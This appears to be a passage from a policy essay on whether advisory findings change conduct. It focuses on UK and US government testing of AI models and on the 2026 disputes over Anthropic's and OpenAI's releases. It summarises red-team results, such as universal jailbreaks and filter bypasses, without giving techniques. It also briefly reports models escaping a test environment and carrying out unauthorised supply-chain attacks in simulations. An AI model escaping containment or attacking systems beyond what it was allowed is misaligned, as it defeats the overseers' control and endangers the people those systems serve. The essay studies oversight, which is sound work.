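The hospital would now rather spend 50 to fix the problem. The numbers are invented, but they show why the effect of a duty to reply depends heavily on what happens to the reply.

The evidence from coroners fits the objection better. Naming appears to have affected whether organisations replied, but the one close study of their replies found much evasion. There is no comparison with what these organisations would have done without a duty to reply, and they might have done still less.

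A New Zealand case suggests what can happen without a duty to reply. Graeme Rabbits, a construction worker, died in Auckland in 2018 when the parking brake on a heavy lifting vehicle failed. The coroner found that type of brake inherently unsafe and made recommendations, many of them to the national transport agency, which did not have to follow them or explain why not. Radio New Zealand's *Calls for coroner recommendations to be enforced* (2026) reports that the agency rejected the finding and said the brakes were safe if people used, serviced and tested them correctly. It still planned new warning labels and a safety video, and organised free workshops for mechanics. Rabbits's father wants it to stop imports of vehicles with the brake, but it has not done so.

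The agency had no legal duty to reply, but it took the easier steps, some of which it was already working on, and publicly gave a reason for refusing to halt the imports. A duty to reply would have added a formal answer to each recommendation, but this case gives little reason to think it would have halted the imports. However, the father had campaigned for eight years and the press was paying attention. Most findings have no such advocate, and a duty to reply probably makes more difference to those.

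### The features that give a reply some force

A finding needs to reach someone who can act on it. In the study of blood-thinning drugs, ambulance services answered five of the seven reports they received, while professional bodies answered four of 21. A professional body can often only issue guidance, so it may see the problem as somebody else's. Sending a report to many recipients also makes it easier for each to leave the work to the others. One report on the Chief Coroner's lists went to at least six bodies, including a government department, a medicines regulator and two medical colleges. Reports also have to go to the correct address, and the Chief Coroner has sent coroners updated contact details for government departments.

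A deadline for replying does the most good if it falls before the operator makes its decision. Federal agencies that reject habitat advice must explain why before they approve the project, while they can still change it cheaply. A hospital replies to a coroner after a death, often long after, and none of its later decisions has to wait for the reply. The 56-day deadline therefore governs only when the hospital must respond. According to Clyde & Co, two replies were still missing two years after they were due.

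Naming organisations that fail to reply takes little effort and seems to work on those that care about their reputations. Clyde & Co worry that this creates a two-tier system, in which conscientious organisations answer and the rest carry on as before. Johnson's finding about unions suggests the same, since the threat of bad publicity influenced only employers whose workers could act on it. Publicity also becomes less effective as it becomes more common. Hill Dickinson argue that each report may attract less attention as coroners issue more of them, whereas OSHA reserved its press releases for large penalties. Publicity also can't put pressure on an operator when the finding stays confidential, as the results of many government tests of AI models do.

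Follow-up matters most because it is the only one of these features that gives operators a reason to avoid empty promises. The National Transportation Safety Board asks for replies within 90 days and follows them up, yet railroads still put off train control for decades, so follow-up cannot make an operator accept a very large cost. But it does let the public see which promises are still outstanding, which the coroners' system cannot do.

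A follow-up system would not need to turn coroners into regulators. Present guidance already allows a coroner to pass an inadequate reply to a body that oversees the organisation. If health and prison inspectors also routinely checked what an organisation had promised a coroner and whether it had done it, more conduct would probably change than under the present lists. But part of the improvement would come from the inspectors' legal powers, not from the duty to reply.

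## What AI developers changed after governments tested their models

Unlike coroners, whose reports are mostly public, government institutes that test AI models usually report to the developer in private. Outsiders learn of a finding only if the institute or the developer describes it. These public accounts include several cases in which a developer repaired its safeguards after a test, but none in which a developer delayed or cancelled a release because of a test finding alone.

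### How the institutes test a model

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test whether advanced models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. They also try to get around the safeguards meant to withhold such help. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to a page of that name on the website of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

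Developers take part in government testing voluntarily. By February 2024, UK AISI had begun testing models before their release. Later that year, NIST announced the first American testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The two institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude that November and an OpenAI model in December, as NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes.

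In a pre-deployment evaluation, the developer gives testers access to a model before its public release, often including a version with weaker safeguards or none. The testers use that version to measure what the model can do, then attack the protected version and tell the developer about any weaknesses. The developer decides how to respond, and neither institute can block a release. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody at the AI companies or in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Developers therefore don't even have to reply to its findings, as recipients of a coroner's report must.

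On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and listed "voluntary product improvements" among the agreements' purposes. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day. It had agreed one with Google DeepMind in December 2025.

### Repairs to safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the most detailed accounts of fixes on 12 September 2025, when each described a year or more of work with both institutes.

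OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers two products, including ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. In July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session. CAISI's testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but then found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

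Between May and August 2025, UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to cause biological harm. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing the product's settings, enforcing its policies differently or retraining the automated filters that detect dangerous requests.

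Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how US and UK government testers found several ways to get prohibited requests past the filters for its Claude models. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually, and in one case it redesigned the safeguard's architecture to remove a whole class of weakness. It didn't report how long any of the repairs took.

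Later tests were less reassuring. In spring 2026, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak, a general method of bypassing safeguards, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every harmful cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. UK AISI could not confirm that the final version worked, because of a configuration problem that Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports.

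UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests of the next model family, again often within hours. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the release, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported jailbreaks. It then released the models, although UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

| Model | Tests | Tester | Finding | What the developer changed | How fast | Who reports it |
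|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | CAISI | Two security flaws | Fixed both | One business day | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | May–August 2025 | UK AISI | More than a dozen reports of weaknesses in biological safeguards | Settings, enforcement and filters | Over about three months of repeated tests | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Before mid-September 2025 | Both | Several ways past the filters | Patches and one redesign | Not reported | Anthropic |
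| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | UK AISI | A universal jailbreak for cyber requests | Several updates, with the final version unverified | Not reported | The Decoder and Digital Watch, citing UK AISI |
| GPT-5.6 | Before 9 July 2026 | UK AISI | Universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round | Mitigations for the jailbreaks reported | By launch | OpenAI |

The list is probably incomplete. Transformer, for example, reports that Anthropic's system card for its Mythos and Fable models lists several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but does not say what Anthropic did about them.

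### How much the repairs prove

Four organisations vouched for the 2025 repairs, but not independently. OpenAI and Anthropic published posts on the same day. NIST cited those posts as describing "concrete security improvements" resulting from CAISI's work, and UK AISI referred its readers to them. All four had reason to present the work as a success. A success would help the companies show that voluntary testing works, which weakens the case for compulsory testing, and would help the institutes justify their budgets. The GPT-5.5 case is more credible because UK AISI admitted that it could not tell whether the repair had worked.

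CAISI was involved in only two of the five cases, though it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Developers did not necessarily ignore the rest, since some evaluations may have found nothing to repair and others may have led to unannounced repairs. Calculating an acceptance rate would require a public record like the National Transportation Safety Board's.

OpenAI might have made many of the same repairs without government involvement. Four private organisations also tested GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI mitigated all their findings before launch. Private testers have no state power, so this supports the expertise view that a developer will often fix a flaw once a competent tester demonstrates it. On the yardstick for the operator's choice, the test raises *B*, the developer's own gain from avoiding the harm, because criminals could find the same flaw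 and use it against the developer's customers.

Government testers seem to have found weaknesses that others missed. OpenAI had put its 2025 biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, and UK AISI still reported over a dozen weaknesses. Real attackers might not have found these as easily, because UK AISI had unusually good access, including to the reasoning of the automated monitors that check the model's output.

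Transformer reports that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with multiple findings and CAISI with none. CAISI's smaller budget may be one reason. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. CAISI may also have made findings that the companies could not disclose.

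A developer can repair every weakness that testers report without making its model much harder to misuse. Suppose that a model has 50 equally obvious weaknesses, that an attacker needs six hours on average to find one, and that testers report five, all of which the developer repairs. If the search time rises in proportion as weaknesses disappear, the attacker now needs

$$6 \times \frac{50}{45} \approx 6.7\ \text{hours}$$

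The developer has acted on every finding and delayed the attacker by 40 minutes. Anthropic's redesign is therefore more valuable than a patch, because it could remove many related weaknesses at once.

The biological safeguards of 2025 probably improved by more than this. According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that they had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alerts that a real attacker would probably have lost their account. No comparable assessment exists for the cyber safeguards in GPT-5.6, though UK AISI expected that more jailbreaks would be found.

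### Delayed and restricted releases

Repairing a safeguard usually costs much less than delaying a model. If a hypothetical model would bring in $10 million a day, and 20 engineers, each costing $2,000 a day, needed ten working days to repair a safeguard, the repair would cost $400,000. A two-week delay would cost $140 million, though the developer might recover some of that revenue later. The record of repairs is therefore weak evidence of whether a developer would postpone a release on an institute's advice.

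Developers restricted several releases in 2026, but none of these cases shows that a test finding alone caused a delay. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology and security companies because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* presents this as Anthropic's own choice and cites UK AISI's evaluation only as confirmation of the model's abilities. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview on 26 June because the US government asked it to, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in that decision.

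Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June after the government imposed export controls. The controls followed a report from Amazon researchers, not a government test. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new filter while the controls were in force, even though it considered the reported weakness minor and the filter blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, but the repair does not belong in the table because it followed a binding order.

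The public record may leave out some delays. A developer that postponed a launch by a week to finish a repair would have little reason to announce it, and OpenAI repaired weaknesses while preparing for launches in both 2025 and 2026. It is unclear whether either institute has ever asked a developer to wait. A report of a weakness in a safeguard, like a coroner's report, leaves the remedy to the recipient, so OpenAI may not have rejected any advice when it released GPT-5.6 even though UK AISI expected more jailbreaks. OpenAI argued that an attacker would have to get past several barriers to cause severe harm, and said it would keep testing after launch.

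Developers can also avoid a finding by withholding the model from testers. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic gave no public explanation. It did let comparable American organisations test the model, and British officials suspected growing protectionism among American developers.

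Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth". The case supports the narrower point that a developer can end an institute's early access at any time. An institute might soften its findings to keep that access, much as a wildlife agency might avoid a jeopardy opinion that would provoke a fight. UK AISI's publications show no sign of this. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it published an investigation of a similar attack by Mythos 5. Its private reports to developers could still be gentler or harsher than what it publishes.

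### Chinese models tested without an agreement

CAISI also evaluates Chinese models without an agreement with their developers. It can do this because the companies release many of them as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. NIST lists evaluations of several models from DeepSeek, including one of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Two more reports on Chinese models followed in July.

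CAISI judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June. NIST (2026) noted that the model's safeguards seemed harder to defeat than those of other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, but that anyone running an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

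CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the scores compare the models' abilities, not the safety of the public versions.

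There is no clear evidence that Moonshot changed course after the assessment. In October 2026 it released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, lists software security among the model's strengths. That skill helps defenders as well as attackers, so it doesn't show that Moonshot ignored the assessment. If Moonshot did strengthen its safeguards, it could also have been because of an incident in August, when Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet, according to a letter from Representative Ro Khanna (2026) to the Secretary of Commerce.

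An open-weight developer that wanted to act on such a finding could remove dangerous material from the training data. This suits open-weight models better than a filter does, because users can run the model without the filter. UK AISI reported in October that this method worked well on open-weight protein models, but that further training could undo it.

There is also little sign that users responded to the reports on Chinese models. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* attributes GLM-5.2's appeal to its open licence and to prices as low as a quarter of those for comparable American models. New American restrictions on Claude had also made open-weight models more attractive. Mixed safeguards would not necessarily deter a business that chose GLM-5.2 for these reasons, because safeguards mainly protect other people from misuse. CAISI also described the model as probably the most capable of its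 kind, which might even encourage such a business to use it. Figures on how many businesses used the Chinese models before and after each report would help settle this, but there seem to be none.

### Secrecy since mid-2026

In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on AI, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Hindustan Times, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal). They said the White House had also made CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements. The Commerce Department removed it without explanation, according to TNW's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. On 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and another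 White House official asking them to let CAISI resume publishing (summarised in Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

CAISI still published its GLM-5.2 report on 17 July and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, so the halt was not complete. Both reports are about Chinese models, so officials may have exempted foreign developers or relaxed the instruction for a time. The reports then seem to have stopped. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI no longer published its research, and late that month NIST's page for the centre still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment as its latest news.

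Even CAISI's reports on Chinese models had become narrower. In August, Khanna asked why CAISI no longer published results on whether the models spread propaganda or censored their answers, although the administration's AI plan had called for such evaluations.

The order to stop publishing evaluations probably changed less for American developers. Joint public reports had covered their models in 2024, but CAISI had left most of its 40 or more evaluations unpublished even before the order. Outsiders knew about the 2025 fixes mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to describe them.

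The government has also withheld the rules for its newer testing programme. Axios reported in August that the White House would not publish the criteria or name the companies covered (cited in Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*). A lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of records in September, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration later refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

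Publishing the details of an unrepaired weakness would help attackers, but an institute can wait for the repair and then describe the weakness in general terms, as UK AISI did with GPT-5.5. If the institute publishes nothing, a developer that ignores a finding loses no customers or reputation over it, so *R* stays at zero unless somebody leaks the result. Researchers also cannot tell whether the developer ignored a warning or the test found nothing.

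Confidential results are also easier for officials to suppress. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Because the results are not published, neither side can cite a finding that changed under the new arrangement.

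## Whether the US requests to AI developers in 2026 were voluntary in practice

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer complied with officials because the results of a government test worried it or because refusing looked dangerous. Two episodes in June 2026 come closest to separating these motives. The government used a legal order to force Anthropic's newest models off the market. Two weeks later, it only asked OpenAI to restrict a model of similar ability, and OpenAI agreed. The White House called such cooperation voluntary, while critics said the government had started to license AI models without admitting it.

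### The executive order

President Trump first planned to sign an order on AI model reviews on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had telephoned that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry worry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system.

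Trump signed a revised version, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), on 2 June. It directed several agencies to design a framework that developers could choose to join. A developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency would decide using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which officials would help to choose. The order also stated that nothing in this part authorised a compulsory licence or advance clearance for new models.

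The 30 days precede the release to trusted partners, not the public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not limit how long a model may stay with those partners. It also argues that the disclaimer gave up a power the president did not have, because he could not lawfully have created a compulsory scheme without a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes the risk that major developers might decline to take part, leaving gaps in the review.

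The agencies had until 1 August to write the framework, so when officials approached Anthropic and OpenAI in June, neither company had agreed rules to follow.

### Anthropic receives a request, then an order

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. It had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 11 June Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic says that at 1 p.m. they gave it a 90-minute deadline without providing details of the threat.

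The two sides disagree about how Anthropic responded. Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (post summarised in Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The models were still available when the deadline passed.

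Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, and warned of civil and criminal penalties, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). US export law treats giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. When Amodei telephoned to say the letter would take the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal (Axios, *How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

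Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws, but the company obeyed the directive. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic also promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside their testers, and computing power for their research. It described these commitments as partly a continuation of existing work.

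Some weeks before the order, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off one telecommunications company's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it complied quickly. Anthropic followed a request that meant losing one customer, but did not withdraw a model with a mass public market until it received an order. This is what the cost view predicts, although Anthropic may also have thought the earlier request better founded.

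### OpenAI receives only a request

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the release to partners that officials had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic, discussed GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June.

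Two days later OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was doing so at the government's request and that this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It added that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them.

On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, after further testing by CAISI and meetings with officials. A White House official disputed that description, telling Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The public launch took place on 9 July.

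| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Status when officials intervened | Released three days earlier | Not yet released |
| What officials first asked for | Withdrawal, or by some accounts a repair | A launch limited to approved partners |
| Developer's response | Left the models available | Agreed |
| Legal order | Yes, the same day | None |
| Time without general access | 19 days | 13 days |
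| Government finding made public at the time | None | None |

### What the comparison can show

June 2026 is the nearest thing to an experiment comparing orders with requests, because the same administration dealt with two direct rivals that month over the same danger. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* cites a source who said that OpenAI and the administration both considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI complied with the request even though it had no legal duty to hold the model back and a delay cost it sales.

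Segerson and Miceli's model of background threats offers one explanation. Suppose that each day without a general release costs a developer the same amount. OpenAI's restriction lasted 13 days and Anthropic's 19, so OpenAI would comply if it put the chance of a similar order above

$$q = \frac{13}{19} \approx 68\%$$

An order might well harm the developer twice as much per day, because it cuts off people who already depend on the model and some of the developer's own employees. The threshold would then fall to 34%, so OpenAI did not need to be certain of an order to find compliance worthwhile. On 26 June it did not know how long either restriction would last, but it knew that Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks with no public date for their return.

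But OpenAI might have agreed without that example. It was already working with the administration on the release before 12 June, according to Axios. It was also delaying a launch, which is usually much easier than withdrawing a product that customers already use. And with Fable off the market, OpenAI had less reason to fear losing customers to Anthropic during the first days of the delay.

It is also uncertain how much the request changed the release. Altman wrote that GPT-5.6 was launching in limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". But OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release, and was mainly surprised by how severe the limits were (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). OpenAI also gave a safety reason for a phased release in its announcement, saying that tests cannot capture every way people may use a model.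 If it would have chosen a short, broad preview anyway, the government caused only part of the delay.

Anthropic's other disputes with the government make the threat harder to interpret. Earlier in the year, the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. The administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which the company is challenging in court. Sacks denied that this dispute had any connection with the export controls. If OpenAI believed him, it had good reason to expect similar treatment. If it thought officials were singling out Anthropic for punishment, it had less to fear, unless it concluded that opposing the administration on anything was dangerous.

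Two companies are too few to separate these explanations, and there is no earlier request of this kind to a developer that had not just seen a rival lose its models. The order to Anthropic probably made refusal less attractive to OpenAI, but nobody has shown that it was decisive.

The episodes are even weaker evidence about the effect of expert findings. Lutnick did not detail the government's concern in his letter, and the government reportedly made its request to OpenAI because of GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" ability. OpenAI maintained that the model's hacking ability was below the "critical" level in its own safety policy. There was no published conclusion for OpenAI to accept or reject, so its compliance does not show that government testers had persuaded it.

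### Licensing or cooperation

Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, argued on the day of OpenAI's limited launch that the order of 2 June had in practice created an involuntary licensing system (*What Should Be Done*, Foundation for American Innovation, 2026). He added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

Adam Conner reached a similar conclusion in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner accepts that no single step amounted to licensing and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he argues that together the steps let the president decide which standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. He considers the export controls an implicit threat to every later developer, and says OpenAI certainly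 took note of them. The timing makes that inference about OpenAI reasonable, but he offers no evidence from inside the company.

The best support for the licensing view comes from the government. The day after the order to Anthropic, an administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. This sounds like a rule and is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer Trump had signed eleven days earlier. The letter also imposed a licence requirement in the ordinary sense on Anthropic, since supplying the models to a foreigner without approval would have broken the law.

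A company that sells an unlicensed drug commits an offence even if nobody warned it, but OpenAI would have broken no law by launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Officials would have had to decide on an order, find a legal basis for it and defend it if OpenAI sued. Anthropic's experience had shown that they could decide on an order in an afternoon, but a legal challenge might have exposed how weak their powers were.

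OpenAI described its compliance as a short-term step while the government worked out a repeatable process. Altman later called the experience "a very productive process", according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). His praise is weak evidence because a company that needs officials' goodwill has little reason to complain about them. But OpenAI did complain about the restriction the day it took effect, which makes its stated reasons somewhat more credible.

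Developers may also gain from the arrangement. Just Security argues that a few leading companies can use a partnership with the White House to strengthen their hold on the market, because they help write the framework and choose who gets early access. If so, OpenAI stood to benefit from cooperating, in addition to avoiding whatever it might have lost by refusing. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the private framework, which Just Security's argument would explain.

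Some supporters of early review objected to how the government carried it out. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing a week before Trump signed the order, thought the security benefits of a voluntary review justified the delay. They warned that without a settled process, officials would make case-by-case demands through back channels and overreact in an emergency. Events the following month confirmed their warning, although the order they had wanted was by then in force.

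In August the policy consultant De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, likewise called early review reasonable in principle. She wrote that the process had so far relied on government pressure and on developers probably judging that resisting would be worse for them than complying. She compared this with encryption, where the government kept its assessment methods classified but published the key lengths that triggered export controls, so developers could know their obligations in advance. Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set out in statute.

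These writers therefore agree with Ball and Conner about much of what happened, and disagree mainly with people who want no review at all. Semafor's *View* partly defends the secrecy, arguing that the reviews mostly give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That could justify hiding the test results, but it is a poor reason to hide which models the framework covers.

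### Where persuasion becomes coercion

US law has no general ban on officials asking companies for favours. The limits on such requests come largely from the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and the U.S. Supreme Court set them out in two cases about officials who had issued no binding order.

The first case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), concerned a Rhode Island commission that listed books it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or punish a seller, so its lists were advisory findings in form. But it sent them to a wholesaler with a reminder that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what the wholesaler had done. The wholesaler stopped supplying the books. The Court held the scheme unconstitutional, rejecting Rhode Island's argument that the commission had only given advice, because people do not lightly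 disregard officials' thinly veiled threats of prosecution.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that New York's chief insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers to drop it after a school shooting. Vullo had publicly urged companies to consider the risks to their reputations. According to the complaint, she also privately told Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would overlook other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this conduct, if the allegations were true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a view and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not threaten government action to punish or suppress it.

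The Court asked whether a reasonable listener would take the official's conduct as a threat. It considered the official's words and tone, whether the official had regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

The public record on these factors is mixed for GPT-5.6. The offices that made the request don't administer export controls, but Lutnick's department does, and he was talking to Altman at the time. OpenAI publicly called it a request and did not say that anyone had threatened it. No account of the conversations mentions a penalty. A court could still consider the order to Anthropic as context, since an official may not need to state a threat that the government has just carried out against a rival.

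OpenAI would also have to show that the government was suppressing speech. Courts have treated published computer code as protected expression, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter to Anthropic might fail on this ground. He also doubted that the export laws cover a model that customers only reach over the internet. But a government that restricts a model because it can break into computers is not obviously punishing a viewpoint the way Vullo allegedly did. Anthropic might have a stronger claim if it could prove that officials were retaliating for its public positions. A secret demand that a model give politically acceptable answers, which Conner fears, would be much more like the Rhode Island case.

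Customers who could not use GPT-5.6 would find it even harder to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that people who blamed federal pressure for social media companies' removal of their posts lacked standing, because they had not shown that officials, rather than the companies' own policies, were likely to cause such removals in future. A court hearing a claim about GPT-5.6 would have the same difficulty as a researcher in separating the effect of the government's request from OpenAI's own reasons for releasing the model in stages.

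The two developers had little to gain from a ruling. Both restrictions ended within three weeks, much less time than most lawsuits take, and each company needed to deal with the same officials over its next model. The First Amendment may therefore limit what officials are willing to say more than it helps a developer that has already received a request.

### Reviews since the framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time (Axios, 2026, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). The next day officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and those present agreed to the framework. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

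OpenAI then submitted its next major model, Astra, for review. Altman told Axios that the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). This remark is consistent with either view, since a company could say it because it trusts the testers or because it sees no realistic alternative. Astra was also the first model OpenAI itself rated critical for hacking ability, so the company had more reason to want outside tests than with GPT-5.6. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* mentions no request to delay the model or limit its customers.

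No developer seems to have publicly refused a US review since June. This is hard to interpret because the framework's secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing how many developers the government asked, or how many quietly refused or complied. Clear evidence that the reviews were voluntary would be a developer declining one, launching a model as capable as Astra and suffering no penalty.

The closest thing so far to a test of whether the requests were voluntary is Anthropic's decision in September to let American organisations test Mythos 5.1 but not to give it to UK AISI before release. The United States had taken an Anthropic model off the market less than three months earlier, which Britain had never done. This fits the view that developers cooperate where refusal is dangerous for them, though Anthropic has not said this was its reason.

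## What advisory findings on frontier AI would need in order to change conduct

UK AISI had no power to penalise Anthropic for releasing Mythos 5.1 before the institute's testers had seen it, and could not have made the company act on their findings. Fish and Wildlife Service biologists have more influence over a dam because the Endangered Species Act backs their opinion with duties, penalties and legal protections. A legislature could back tests of AI models in a similar way without letting the testers give orders.

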